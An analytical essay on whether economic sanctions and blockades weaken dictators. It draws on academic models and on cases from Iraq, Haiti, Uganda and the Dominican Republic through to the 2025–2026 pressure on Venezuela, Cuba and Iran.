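In *International Economic Sanctions Against a Dictator* (2004), Kaempfer, Lowenberg and Mertens assume that a dictator stays in power by repressing opponents and buying loyalty, both of which cost money. Sanctions can make repression more expensive if he can no longer import police equipment, or if his opponents become more united and harder to suppress. They can also make loyalty more expensive, because supporters who see a serious alternative will want more to stay. But loyalty becomes cheaper if people rally around him, and profits from smuggling give him more to spend.

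In this model, a dictator loses power and represses less if repression and loyalty both become more expensive and the public does not rally behind him. Sanctions that impoverish the country will not weaken him, and may make him stronger, if there is no organised opposition to take advantage of them.

Wood, who summarises the model, objects that its creators never tested it against data. He also doubts that a weaker dictator will be less violent, since a frightened ruler has more reason to use force. His own results support this second point, but they do not contradict the argument about the opposition, because a ruler can become more brutal even as he comes closer to losing power.

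Oechslin (2011), in *Targeting Autocrats*, concentrates on public services. His model has four main assumptions:

- Citizens earn more when the government provides public goods, such as roads and clean water. The ruling elite keeps whatever revenue it does not spend on them.
- Sanctions make the whole economy less productive, and they end as soon as the country becomes a democracy.
- Citizens decide together whether to revolt. A revolt costs each of them some income and may fail, but if it succeeds the country becomes a democracy for good.
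- Losing a dollar hurts a poor person more than a rich one.

A numerical example shows why a ruler might then cut services on purpose. Suppose a citizen earns $100 and would lose $10 of it by joining a revolt. Sanctions halve both figures, so he earns $50 and would lose $5, still a tenth of his income. But he now has more to gain from a revolt, because success would end the sanctions.

The ruler responds by cutting public services until the citizen earns only $20. A revolt still costs the citizen $5, which is now a quarter of his income, and he may need that money to feed his family. The cuts also give him more reason to want the ruler gone. But in the model, the sacrifice grows faster than the benefit, because the sacrifice is certain and immediate, while the benefit comes later and only if the revolt succeeds.

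The effect of sanctions depends on how severe they are. Mild sanctions change nothing. Under stronger sanctions, the ruler cuts services to the minimum and nobody revolts, so citizens suffer from both the sanctions and the cuts. Only the most severe sanctions work, because the ruler has nothing left to cut, and citizens then revolt repeatedly until they succeed. The severity required is higher where revolts are dangerous or unlikely to succeed. If the police were effective enough, it might be higher than any sender could impose.

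Governments may nevertheless find moderate sanctions attractive. Whang's *Playing to the Home Crowd* found that American presidents became more popular when they imposed sanctions, even though the sanctions were unlikely to achieve their goals. A president who wants to look firm has little reason to impose severe ones.

Oechslin's model leaves out two of the usual reasons why dictatorships survive or fall. In it, citizens have no trouble acting together, and no officer or minister changes sides. His claim about why rulers cut services is also difficult to test, because a government that has lost its income will cut them whether or not it fears a revolt.

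### Iraq, 1990–2003

The UN Security Council imposed a nearly complete trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Iraq had been importing most of its food. Within weeks the government introduced a monthly ration of basic foods, such as flour, rice, sugar and cooking oil, which it sold for a token price. Each registered household had a ration card and collected its food from a local shopkeeper whom the government had appointed as its agent.

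The embargo made this ration far more valuable. For example, a hypothetical family earns $100 a month before sanctions, and the ration saves it $20 on food, a fifth of its income. If sanctions halve the family's pay to $50 and double the price of food, the same ration saves it $40, or four-fifths of its income. The government is handing out the same food, and may be much poorer than before, but the family can no longer manage without it.

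A family that depended on government rations had strong reasons to avoid trouble. Officials who controlled the ration cards could punish people without arresting them, and a family that fled or hid would have trouble collecting its food. The ration register also told the government who lived where. The ration kept many people alive, and there was no obvious way to feed so many quickly without the state. But it also made them more dependent on the government that the sanctions were meant to weaken.

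Relief from abroad increased the amount of food without ending this dependence. Under the UN's oil-for-food programme, which began at the end of 1996, Iraq could sell oil and use part of the income to buy food and medicine. UN agencies distributed the supplies in the Kurdish north, but the Iraqi government distributed them elsewhere through its ration system. Shortly before the 2003 invasion, UN agencies estimated that about 60% of Iraqis depended on the ration. Saddam's government also collected bribes on the programme's contracts and smuggled oil outside it.

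The government also used supplies to punish people. Oechslin cites one account in which it subjected about 3.1 million people to a "total internal embargo", cutting them off from state services and much of the economy. Most of them probably lived in the Kurdish north, which Baghdad had blockaded in 1991. According to another account he cites, the government withheld medical supplies from ordinary citizens. The sanctions period was disastrous for civilians, although researchers still dispute how many died.

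Dependence on rations did not make Iraqis loyal. In March 1991, seven months after the embargo began, people in most of the country's provinces rose against Saddam, mainly in reaction to the army's defeat in Kuwait. The Republican Guard crushed the revolt outside the Kurdish north. Fear of another massacre may explain the quiet that followed at least as well as dependence on rations does. Rations also explain little about why senior officers stayed loyal, since they had other privileges and had seen what happened to colleagues whom Saddam suspected.

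Oechslin thinks the sanctions on Iraq were strong enough to make the ruler cut services but too weak to make citizens revolt. Yet Wallensteen identifies only two other UN sanctions programmes that were as comprehensive, those on Rhodesia and Yugoslavia. If an embargo on that scale was too weak, sanctions strong enough to cause a revolt in a well-policed country are probably unachievable in practice.

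### Haiti, 1991–94

The officers who overthrew Haiti's elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in 1991 held power for three years. The Organization of American States imposed sanctions after the coup, and the UN later joined. National income per person fell by almost 10% a year. In the accounts that Oechslin collects, the new authorities seized farmers' earnings, impounded medicine and humanitarian fuel, and abandoned vaccination programmes. They let public services almost stop and relied on force, whereas Saddam's government kept households dependent by feeding them.

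The UN also tried to reach the officers personally by freezing their bank accounts. It suspended its sanctions in August 1993, when a settlement seemed near, reimposed them in October and tightened them in May 1994. In September 1994 the officers agreed to go, after a delegation led by former president Jimmy Carter came to negotiate while American forces were about to invade. Wallensteen counts the outcome as a success for sanctions, though he adds that the threat of an American invasion contributed to it. Oechslin counts it as a failure, because it took an American military operation to restore democracy.

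## Are rulers who live on foreign revenue easier to bring down?

A ruler can protect himself with rations, bribes and loyal policemen only while he has the income to pay for them. If he does not tax his citizens much, that income often comes from abroad, and foreign governments can sometimes cut it off.

### Which dictators fall under sanctions

Escribà-Folch and Wright (2010), in *Dealing with tyranny*, tested whether sanctions destabilise some kinds of dictator more than others. They studied dictatorships from 1960 to 1997 using survival models, which estimate a ruler's risk of losing office. They also corrected for the selection problem that Licht later raised about Marinov's estimates.

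Sanctions made personalist dictators more likely to lose power, through both regular and irregular exits. They had little effect on leaders' survival in single-party and military regimes. This is compatible with Licht's small average effect, because an average over all leaders can hide a larger effect on some of them.

General fragility does not explain the pattern. Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti cite a 1999 finding by the political scientist Barbara Geddes that military regimes are the most fragile kind of dictatorship. Officers easily split into factions, and many would rather give up power than see the army divided. If sanctions only brought down governments that were already weak, military rulers would have fallen most often.

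### Where the money comes from

Escribà-Folch and Wright attribute the difference to how each kind of regime raises money. Personalist rulers and monarchs rely more on foreign aid and trade taxes to pay their supporters. These sources need little cooperation from citizens, since a few customs officers at a port can collect an export tax. When sanctions cut this revenue, the ruler can no longer pay the people who keep him in office. Single-party and military regimes respond by collecting more tax at home and shifting money from other uses to cooptation and repression.

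Suppose two governments each raise $50 million a year. A personalist ruler collects $40 million from a tax on coffee exports and $10 million from other taxes. A ruling party collects $10 million from exports and $40 million from taxes on wages and shop sales. If an embargo stops all exports, the party can replace the lost money by collecting a quarter more from its other taxes. The personalist ruler would have to collect five times as much from his other taxes, probably with a tax office he had never bothered to build up.

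Malawi under Hastings Banda, discussed earlier, shows how quickly such a system can run short of money. According to Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti, Banda's party helped ministers and members of parliament buy into the tobacco and sugar monopolies and gave chiefs in the central region regular state aid. After donors suspended aid in the spring of 1992, the country ran short of foreign currency and the economy shrank by about 7%. Banda asked China and North Korea to replace the money, but neither did, and in October he announced the referendum that ended one-party rule.

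But the protests had begun in March, after Catholic bishops called for greater freedom, and the donors acted in response to Banda's crackdown. He therefore lost the means to buy support just when he most needed it. Without the protests, he might have stayed in power even with less money for his supporters.

There is much less evidence about monarchs. Escribà-Folch and Wright expected them to be vulnerable for the same reason as personalist rulers, but their main finding concerns only personalist rulers. Their later book sorts autocracies into party, personalist and military regimes and leaves out monarchies, which a reviewer in the LSE Review of Books (2016) found disappointing. Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti found the clearest resistance by monarchies when donors suspended aid, but their data include only six episodes against monarchies. Most of today's ruling monarchs are also in the Persian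 Gulf, where oil money makes it hard to isolate the effect of monarchy.

### Giving way is different from losing office

Peksen (2019), in *Autocracies and Economic Sanctions*, found that military and single-party regimes conceded to sanctions less often than democracies did. He found no significant difference between personalist regimes and democracies. This does not prove that the two are equally vulnerable, but it does set personalist rulers apart from other autocrats.

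Peksen used different data from Escribà-Folch and Wright, so their agreement on which regimes resist is fairly strong evidence. They also agree that party and military regimes hold out by combining repression with rewards. In explaining why personalist rulers are weaker, Escribà-Folch and Wright emphasise the loss of foreign revenue, while Peksen emphasises weak institutions that cannot manage the costs of sanctions. These explanations overlap, because a government without a working tax service is both vulnerable to losing foreign revenue and poorly equipped to manage the costs of sanctions.

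Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti counted even partial concessions as progress. The table gives their estimates, in percentage points, of how much each type of regime changed the chance of progress, after allowing for income per person. A regime could belong to more than one type.

| Kind of rule | All sanctions | Aid suspensions only |
|---|---|---|
| Single-party | −29 | −34 |
| Military | −23 | −31 |
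| Personalist | −4 | −3 |

The figures for personalist regimes are too small to distinguish from zero. Those for military governments depend on how regimes are classified. When Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti used another standard list of regimes, military governments no longer appeared to resist sanctions better than others. The finding that single-party regimes resist sanctions is safer, since nearly everyone who has studied the question agrees on it.

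Frequent concessions may not help a sender that wants a ruler gone. A personalist ruler who is running out of money can give up a weapons programme, get the sanctions lifted and go back to paying his supporters. Gaddafi did roughly this. His concession shows that the pressure affected him, but it also helped keep him in power.

Elections may account for some of the apparent weakness of personalist rulers. In *Aid Sanctions and Hybrid Regimes*, Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti (2026) compared full dictatorships with hybrid regimes, which hold multiparty elections but regularly violate civil rights, and found that hybrid regimes were significantly more vulnerable to sanctions. A personalist ruler who holds elections can lose one when the money runs out. A ruler who needed nobody's consent would presumably not hold elections he could lose, so the results for personalist regimes may overstate his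 vulnerability.

### Amin's coffee

Idi Amin, who took power in Uganda in a 1971 coup and ruled until 1979, fits Escribà-Folch and Wright's description very well. By the late 1970s coffee earned nearly all of the country's foreign currency, and the United States bought 43% of Uganda's coffee exports in 1976–77.

Amin used coffee to get goods for the people who kept him in power. The Daily Monitor's *Illicit coffee trade saves Amin's government from collapse* retells an April 1978 Washington Post report about a cargo plane leaving Stansted airport, near London. The plane smelled strongly of coffee and carried Land Rover tyres, cases of Scotch whisky, newly printed Ugandan banknotes and aircraft parts for the police air wing. Three armed men from Amin's secret police were on board.

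The United States banned trade with Uganda on 10 October 1978. *The United States and Idi Amin* (Nurnberger 1982) describes how Congress forced the embargo on President Carter, whose administration opposed it. The Senate had voted for it 73 to 1. Carter's adviser Brzezinski told him in a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that the measure amounted to a coffee embargo, since coffee made up more than 99% of American imports from Uganda. Brzezinski worried mainly that Amin would retaliate against the 200 or so Americans living there.

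The embargo had little time to work. Amin's troops attacked Tanzania in early October 1978, at about the time the embargo became law, according to The EastAfrican's *Dar's Amin ouster* (2023). The Tanzanian army and Ugandan rebels counter-attacked and drove him from power on 11 April 1979, six months after Congress acted. The law covered only direct trade, so Ugandan coffee could still reach American buyers through other countries.

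Tanzania turned against Amin independently of the American embargo. According to Country Studies' *Military Rule Under Amin*, Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, had opposed Amin since the coup and had sheltered Milton Obote, the president Amin overthrew. Roberts (2014), in *The Uganda–Tanzania War, the Fall of Idi Amin*, used British diplomatic papers to show how Nyerere first hid Tanzania's invasion of Uganda from other governments and later justified it to them. Most African leaders quietly welcomed Amin's fall.

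The loss of coffee money may have weakened Amin's army before the war. Some American coffee companies stopped buying from Uganda months before the law passed. Parts of the army mutinied in 1978, and some historians think Amin attacked Tanzania partly because of those mutinies. If soldiers mutinied because he could no longer supply them, the boycott may have helped start the war that removed him. But the world price of coffee fell by about a third between 1977 and 1978, so he would have been short of money even without the boycott.

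Amin had also survived an earlier and more abrupt stoppage. In 1976 Kenya held up more than 300 fuel trucks bound for Uganda, and Time reported that the streets of Kampala, the capital, emptied of traffic. Amin banned private driving, which left more of the remaining fuel for the government, and cut off Uganda's electricity supply to western Kenya. He stayed in power for almost three more years, with weapons from the Soviet Union. The American embargo probably made his position a little worse, but without the Tanzanian army he could well have survived it.

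### Trujillo's sugar

Rafael Trujillo had controlled the Dominican Republic since 1930, and he and his family owned much of its sugar industry, so lost sugar income hurt him personally as well as the country. In August 1960 the Organization of American States condemned him for trying to assassinate the president of Venezuela. According to the Museo de la Resistencia, a museum about the dictatorship, member states agreed to break diplomatic relations and partly interrupt trade.

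Washington had its own reason to join in. In July 1960 President Eisenhower concluded that Trujillo was distracting attention from Fidel Castro, according to the State Department's *Dominican Republic*. American officials found it hard to ask for sanctions on Castro as a dictator while Trujillo remained in power.

The sanctions cost Trujillo's sugar businesses nearly $20 million in foreign currency, according to the Museo de la Resistencia's *The Trujillo dictatorship in its last days*. On 4 January 1961 the OAS also resolved to suspend exports of petroleum, trucks and spare parts to the Dominican Republic, according to a UN Security Council document from the OAS secretary general, *Letter dated 24 January 1961 from the Secretary General*.

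Trujillo raised taxes, as a ruling party might have done. According to the museum, the new taxes increased discontent, while his frightened relatives hoarded foreign currency. He also had to make an agreement with the International Monetary Fund. This fits Escribà-Folch and Wright's explanation well, except that sanctions had not caused the whole crisis. A month after the first OAS vote, Time reported that sanctions were deepening a recession that had begun with falling commodity prices and heavy spending on arms.

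A group of officers and politicians killed Trujillo on 30 May 1961 with help from American intelligence, according to EBSCO's *Dominican Dictator Rafael Trujillo Is Assassinated*. The economic crisis probably helped the plotters find allies, and EBSCO's account gives fear of a communist revolution as a motive. Some plotters also had private reasons. Antonio de la Maza, one of the leaders, blamed Trujillo for his brother's death. The ban on fuel and spare parts had been in force for less than five months, and a shortage of either played no obvious part in the killing.

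Sanctions may have mattered more after Trujillo's death. His son Ramfis still commanded the armed forces, and the OAS kept its sanctions in place. Time reported that when an OAS team came to decide whether to lift them, 3,000 workers and students waited on the airport road, some with placards reading "We Are Starving" and "Out with the Trujillos". Ramfis fled on his yacht on the night of 17 November, and two of Trujillo's brothers left three days later.

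Pape attributes the family's flight to the threat of an American invasion. But the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume XII, American Republics* shows that American diplomats then bargained with President Joaquín Balaguer over ending the sanctions and setting up a provisional government to prepare for elections. Balaguer was reluctant to leave office, and the talks stalled for a time. Unlike Trujillo, who would have lost everything, he could still hope for a political future if he compromised. The OAS lifted its sanctions in January 1962, after Balaguer agreed to a council of state that would organise elections.

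### Freedom from taxpayers, dependence on buyers

Amin and Trujillo depended little on taxpayers but needed foreigners to buy their coffee and sugar. Rulers who rely on foreign revenue are vulnerable if a few foreign governments control it and agree to cut it off, as Malawi's donors did in 1992. The United States was the largest buyer of Uganda's coffee, but it bought less than half of the exports and acted alone when it stopped buying.

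Foreign revenue is harder to cut off when an exporter has many potential buyers, as with oil. Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti report that Escribà-Folch and Wright qualified their argument in 2015, saying that oil revenue makes dictatorships resilient whatever their type. Oil money comes from abroad just as coffee money does, but an oil exporter that loses one customer can usually sell to another at a discount. A sender would have to persuade most buyers to stop buying, or use its navy to stop the tankers.

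Even aid can protect a ruler if those imposing the sanctions do not control it. In the episodes Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti studied, governments that received more aid were less likely to give in to sanctions, after allowing for income and exports. These governments may have had other donors who kept paying. The share of a ruler's income that comes from abroad is therefore a poor guide to his weakness unless one also knows who pays it and whether the payers would act together.

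In Uganda, the Dominican Republic and Malawi, the foreign money mattered largely because their rulers had people to pay. Officers expected whisky and ministers a share of the monopolies, and they had less reason to stay loyal once these stopped. A ruler who replaced most of those people with machines would still need foreign currency to buy and repair the machines, but running short of it would not turn them against him.

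## What did the blockades of Venezuela, Cuba and Iran achieve?

The United States began stopping tankers of Venezuelan oil by force in December 2025 and tankers of Iranian oil in April 2026. In between, it cut off most of Cuba's imported fuel. Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, lost power only because American soldiers captured him. The governments of Cuba and Iran were still in office in early December 2026, while many of their citizens lacked electricity, medicine or food they could afford.

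### Venezuela: seventeen days and a raid

On 17 December 2025 the United States began to blockade sanctioned oil tankers sailing to or from Venezuela, which earned most of its foreign currency from oil. American forces seized tankers that were carrying Venezuelan oil to Cuba. But the American oil company Chevron kept exporting Venezuelan crude under a licence from the US government.

On 3 January 2026 American aircraft bombed targets around Caracas while special forces captured Maduro, who was flown to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. In the seventeen days since the blockade began, lost oil sales could hardly have caused a revolt, or left the army without fuel in a country that pumps its own oil. Maduro's guards had not deserted him either. The Cuban government said 32 Cuban officers posted to Venezuela died in the raid.

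The raid removed Maduro but left most of his government in place. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president two days later, and the ministers in charge of the police and the army kept their posts at first.

By the rule that made Noriega's Panama a failure for sanctions in Hufbauer and colleagues' count, the blockade of Venezuela failed to remove Maduro.

The blockade may have mattered more after Maduro had gone. The day after the raid, the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the oil "quarantine" would stay in place as leverage over the new government. Venezuelan shipments to Cuba stopped, and by late February Washington was licensing companies to resell Venezuelan oil to Cuban private businesses. Rodríguez also had another reason to comply, since the Americans had just shown that they could seize a president in his own capital. The effects of the two kinds of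 pressure are hard to separate, but Rodríguez could now keep her office by making the concessions Washington wanted.

### Cuba loses its suppliers

For more than two decades Venezuela had sold Cuba cheap oil in return for doctors and security personnel. Those shipments stopped, and by 27 January Mexico, Cuba's other main supplier, had paused its deliveries too. On 29 January President Trump signed an executive order that declared a national emergency and authorised extra tariffs on imports from any country that supplied Cuba with oil, directly or indirectly. In February the United States began to block tankers bound for the island.

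Only the interception of ships was strictly a blockade. The tariff threat was a sanction aimed at Cuba's suppliers. Mexico sells most of its exports to the United States, so it had far more to lose from a tariff than it could gain by supplying Cuba. Such a threat is unusually well suited to removing an outside patron. It worked less well on Russia, which sent Cuba a tanker with 100,000 tonnes of crude at the end of March.

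The shortages spread quickly through civilian life:

| 2026 | What stopped or ran short |
|---|---|
| 9 February | Cuban airports stop refuelling foreign airliners, and several airlines suspend flights |
| Mid-February | Only 44 of Havana's 106 rubbish trucks are running |
| 16 March | The national electricity grid collapses |
| 14 May | The energy ministry warns that the country has run out of diesel and fuel oil |
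| June | The UN human rights office reports food production down by 60% and medicine supplies at 30% of normal |
| Early July | A third nationwide blackout leaves 9.6 million people without power |
| September | Power cuts in Havana last up to 20 hours a day |
| November | More than 100,000 people are waiting for surgery, and 3.5 million are short of water |

The July figure comes from *More hardship in fuel-starved Cuba, hit by third nationwide blackout this year* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in the South China Morning Post. The November figures are less reliable because they appear in *Cuba's hospitals ration care as U.S. widens sanctions* (2026), from the little-known outlet YAC News. The number of foreign visitors had also fallen by about 58% by mid-June.

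The blockade did not cause all of this. Cuba was already struggling to supply enough electricity before January, as Deccan Chronicle's *Agony in Cuba Amid Third Nationwide Blackout in Six Months* (2026) points out, and its power stations were old. Cubans had been protesting over blackouts since 2024. In March 2026 a crowd in the town of Morón attacked the local Communist Party office, and the police arrested five people. The protests did not visibly split the party or the army.

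### Fuel for State Security

Washington deliberately left a gap in the embargo on Cuba. In February it allowed American companies to export fuel to private Cuban businesses, provided none of it reached the government, the army or the state oil company, CUPET, which it sanctioned in June. This trade grew fast. According to 14ymedio, an independent Cuban news site, Cuba received 778,000 barrels of American fuel in June, and its diesel imports were up 250% on May. At about 7.3 barrels to the tonne, that month's American fuel slightly exceeded the Russian tanker's delivery.

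Some of this fuel appears to have gone to the political police. The main evidence is Hernández (2026), *La gasolinera "El Eficiente" surte de combustible al aparato represivo*, a 14ymedio investigation of a CUPET petrol station one block from Villa Marista, the Havana headquarters of State Security. The station served trucks of the special forces known as black berets, vehicles of a state security company, and State Security agents' Suzuki motorcycles. Hernández had no doubt that the petrol came from the United States.

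In *U.S. Fuel Powers Cuban Regime's Repressive Machinery Despite Washington's Restrictions*, Rojas (2026) relays the account of a neighbour who had tipped off 14ymedio. The neighbour said that hundreds of vehicles passed every day, including buses that took Interior Ministry staff to work, and that the area had been without water for days because the authorities had no fuel to send a water truck.

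This evidence comes from one station and was gathered by journalists who oppose the government. It does not show how much fuel State Security received, or whether its agents drove less. The origin of the petrol is also partly inferred. García argues in *Cuerpos represivos y burguesía castrista, destino de combustible importado desde EEUU* that only the state has the money and logistics to import millions of barrels a month. But imports in June were well under one million barrels, and Prime Minister Manuel Marrero said that more than a hundred private companies had permission to sell fuel wholesale. Some could be fronts for the state, and others could be real businesses that sell to anyone who pays.

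Even so, the report is easy to believe, because police forces need so little fuel. Suppose Cuba's security services run 5,000 vehicles and each burns 10 litres a day. They would need 50,000 litres a day, little more than 1% of the roughly 4 million litres a day that Cuba imported from the United States in June. The consultancy Auge put the cost of importing a 25,000-litre tank of fuel at about $50,000, so the two tanks needed each day would cost roughly $36 million a year. The fleet is hypothetical, but even if it were twice as large, an embargo that stopped 95% of Cuba's fuel could still leave the police with as much as they wanted.

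The Cuban case therefore shows who gets fuel when some arrives, but not how State Security would cope if none did.

### What Havana gave up and what it refused

The pressure won concessions from Cuba. On 13 March Miguel Díaz-Canel, the president and head of the Communist Party, confirmed for the first time that his government was negotiating with Washington. Cuba agreed to free 51 political prisoners, and on 3 April it released more than 2,000 prisoners. It also opened the fuel trade to private companies, a large step for a communist government.

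The Cuban government would not give up control of the energy supply. *Trump Proposes Fuel Aid to Cuba with a Major Condition* (Jimenez, 2026) reports a State Department spokesperson's account of an American offer to supply fuel if Cuba privatised its energy sector. Havana turned it down. *Secret U.S.-Cuba Energy Deal Could Have Solved Crisis, But Was Thwarted* (Castillo, 2026) summarises a Miami Herald investigation into an earlier plan that went further. According to the investigation, Washington considered sending oil in exchange for the privatisation of CUPET and Díaz-Canel's removal. The go-between was Colonel Raúl Guillermo Rodríguez Castro, a grandson of former president Raúl Castro.

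That plan resembled what happened in Venezuela, since it would have replaced the president and left the people behind him to negotiate the terms. It also shows that the Castro family could perhaps remove Díaz-Canel, which a crowd in Morón or a patient waiting for an operation could not. In May American prosecutors indicted Raúl Castro over the shooting down of two civilian aircraft in 1996. The charge gave the family a strong reason to hold on to power, because giving it up might now mean prison.

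Peralta (2026), in *Cubans struggle with ongoing fuel shortages and blackouts*, reported on 17 November that Washington was still negotiating with the Castros while the crisis deepened. Díaz-Canel was still president. He said that people expected fewer blackouts and more food from the government's 176 reforms, but gave no date for relief, according to The Rio Times' *Cuba Leader Says People Want Fewer Blackouts* (2026).

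### Iran: the oil exports stop

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. A ceasefire began on 8 April, but talks failed a few days later, and on 13 April the US Navy began stopping ships travelling to or from Iranian ports. Washington lifted this blockade on 18 June under a preliminary peace agreement and restored it on 14 July after the agreement collapsed (Reuters, *Iran says it will use all its tools*, Al-Monitor, 2026). By 5 December Iran had been under blockade for about seven months in total.

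The shipping journal Lloyd's List counted at least 26 ships that had got past the first blockade by 20 April. The Pentagon estimated that Iran had still lost $4.8 billion in oil revenue by 1 May, or about $267 million a day. Trump had claimed $500 million a day. The Pentagon also said that 31 tankers holding 53 million barrels could not leave the Gulf. At about $90 a barrel, that cargo was worth about as much as the estimated loss, so much of the loss may have been revenue from oil that Iran could still sell later.

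Iran had 26 days between the two blockades in which to export oil, and the oil that left then helped to support it for months. In August Iran's central bank governor, Abdolnaser Hemmati, acknowledged that oil exports had effectively stopped. His admission is better evidence than any estimate by the navy enforcing the blockade. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that new exports from the Gulf had stopped completely and that Iran was living off cargoes already at sea. *Iran's currency is getting obliterated* (Ma, 2026) reported that by October Iran was about to run out of oil to sell and was also struggling to collect payment from customers.

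Iran has seven land neighbours and a coast on the Caspian Sea, which American warships cannot reach. In 2023 oil made up at least 40% of its exports, and about a third of the rest, or roughly a fifth of all exports, left by land or air. Even a perfect naval blockade would therefore leave Iran with some foreign income. By early December it was reportedly also selling some oil to Russia across the Caspian and to Iraq by road.

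These routes cannot replace the tankers. In 2024 smugglers took millions of litres of Iranian fuel into Pakistan every day, a trade worth more than $1 billion a year. By the Pentagon's figures, Iran was losing that much roughly every four days in the spring. Lorries also cost more to run than ships, and Euronews reported in September that hauliers were short of spare parts. In November the United States set up Task Force Iron Gate to stop weapons and sanctioned goods from crossing Iran's land borders and the Caspian.

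UANI, an American group that campaigns for more pressure on Iran, judged in its *Iran Shipping Update* (2026) on 4 December that the blockade had "significantly constrained" exports, but that Iran-linked tankers were still carrying oil in other regions.

### The blockade, the war and the January killings

Inflation in Iran rose from 66% in July 2026 to 88.7% in October, when food and drink cost 112.6% more than a year earlier, according to a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan as *Iran’s currency ‘rial’ hits record low 3 million per dollar* (2026). Galestan (2026), in *Iran’s Food Inflation Exceeds 114% as Industrial Action Persists*, puts it at 91% for the month ending 21 November. Galestan writes for an exiled opposition group, but the figure comes from Iran's statistics office and is consistent with the earlier ones.

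The blockade can account for only part of this. An inflation rate for November 2026 measures the change in prices since November 2025, so it includes price rises from before the first blockade and those caused by 40 days of war. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Rial Falls to Near 3 Million to US Dollar* (2026) shows that Reuters attributed the surge to the war. The currency was already under pressure before the February attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran's currency hits record low* (2026).

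The change since July is a better guide. Inflation rose by about 25 percentage points between July and November, while the blockade was in force. The rial fell from 2 million to the dollar in August to 3 million at the end of November, losing a third of its dollar value. But delayed effects of the war, new American sanctions and the fear that fighting would resume also affected this period, so the second blockade probably added at most 25 points to inflation, and likely less.

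In late December 2025, shopkeepers in Tehran began protesting about the collapse of the currency, and the protests spread across the country. Hardship had led to mass protest, as it is supposed to under sanctions, but the police obeyed orders to shoot, and security forces crushed the protests in January. More than 3,000 people died by the government's own count, and human rights groups counted many more.

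All this happened three months before the blockade, so the blockade did not cause the protests. The absence of a second uprising does not prove that the blockade caused too little hardship. Iranians who had seen thousands of people killed in January had good reason to stay at home in October, however high prices were. Foreign bombing may also have discouraged protest or rallied some people to the government.

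The war did more than the blockade to change who governs Iran. It removed Khamenei, but his son Mojtaba succeeded him as supreme leader and the Islamic Republic's institutions survived. Force also removed Venezuela's leader and left most of the regime in place.

### The Revolutionary Guards' money

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the armed force charged with protecting the regime, has its own navy and business interests, and it took a share of the oil trade. On 16 October Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said that the blockade had stopped $25 billion of crude exports, badly strained the Guards' finances and disrupted salary payments to allied armed groups abroad.

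Cooper's forces were enforcing the blockade, so he had an interest in describing it as effective. His claim about strained finances is still plausible, since Hemmati had already admitted that the exports had stopped. But the unpaid people Cooper described were foreign fighters. If he was right, the Guards were cutting payments abroad before they cut them at home, as one would expect, since their first task is to keep the regime in power. These cuts might weaken Iran's influence in Lebanon or Iraq without making Tehran any harder to police.

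The Guards could still fight at sea. On 5 December Press TV's *IRGC vows ‘complete halt to regional oil exports’* (2026) reported a threat by their navy to stop all oil leaving the region. Press TV is Iranian state television and has reason to exaggerate the Guards' strength, but UANI, which opposes Iran's government, also reported increasing Iranian attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran prepares oil tanker convoy to break US naval blockade* reported that Iran was preparing a convoy of more than 14 tankers to challenge the blockade.

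Shortages can also give the government favours to hand out. At the end of November the official exchange rate was about 1.96 million rials to the dollar, while the open market paid as much as 3.04 million. Anyone allowed to buy $1,000 at the official rate could sell it the same day for a profit of about 55%. Governments usually reserve the cheap rate for importers of food and medicine, but an official who decides which importers qualify can favour his friends. That favour is worth more as the currency falls. It would have been worth less in July, when inflation was lower and the rial stronger.

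### Who runs short first

In Cuba and Iran, civilians felt the shortages long before the security forces did. More than half of Havana's rubbish trucks had stopped running within three weeks of the executive order, while State Security was still refuelling its motorcycles seven months after it. In Iran, poor people and those in remote areas suffered most. The Levant Files' *Iran Under Economic and Social Duress* (2026) reports that average inflation over the year to October was 92.3% in the countryside and 74.1% in the towns. It also describes electricity rationing and subsidy cuts as winter began. Venezuela's blockade was too short to provide evidence on this point.

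Part of the explanation is that governments choose who gets supplies first. A government that controls the fuel depots can send a tanker lorry to the police or to a hospital, and it will usually send it to the people who keep it in office. The police also need only a small fraction of a country's fuel, whereas millions of households need food and power every day. A government can therefore supply the police without taking much from hospitals, and leaving the police short would barely help the hospitals.

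Some shortages have little to do with priorities. Large power stations burn fuel oil, so taking petrol from State Security would not have prevented Cuba's blackouts. The water trucks are a better comparison because they run on diesel, as the black berets' trucks generally do.

The Cuban evidence on this is thin, and no comparable report describes how Iran's police get their fuel. Iran also has refineries, so a blockade of its exports would not necessarily leave police cars without petrol. It is more likely to cause trouble by leaving the government unable to pay its men or short of imported parts. Either problem would take longer to appear than a fuel shortage.

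### Do blockades miss the ruler, or need more time?

Sceptics can point out that the pressure fell almost entirely on people who could not remove their rulers. After ten months of fuel shortages the Communist Party still governed Cuba, and after seven months of blockade Iran's Revolutionary Guards were still attacking ships. Under earlier sanctions, too, rulers usually shifted the hardship onto everyone else. On this view, another year of pressure would leave more Cubans and Iranians hungry without leading more officers to defect.

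Supporters of the blockades can reply that ten months is a short time. In the study by Hufbauer and colleagues, failed attempts at regime change lasted eight years on average. Suppose a secure ruler normally has a 2% risk of losing power in any year, and a blockade triples it to 6%. He would still have a 95% chance of staying in power for the first ten months. The fact that two governments lasted until December is therefore weak evidence that the blockades had no effect on their risk of losing power.

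In Iran, moreover, serious economic pressure started late, because the country had oil at sea to sell until about October and the Americans only began trying to close the land and Caspian routes in November. On 28 November Hemmati said that Iran had enough hard currency to pay for basic goods and medicine "for months to come". He meant to reassure people, but he implied that the reserves would not last for years. Once they run out, the government will have to choose more openly between imported wheat and everything else it buys abroad.

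The argument for patience is weaker in Cuba, where fuel imports from the United States have grown over time. Cuban companies spent $156.8 million on this fuel between January and July, over $61 million of it in July alone. Unless Washington closes this gap in the blockade, State Security will probably find fuel easier to obtain next year. Closing it would also take fuel from genuine private businesses and their customers before it affected the police.

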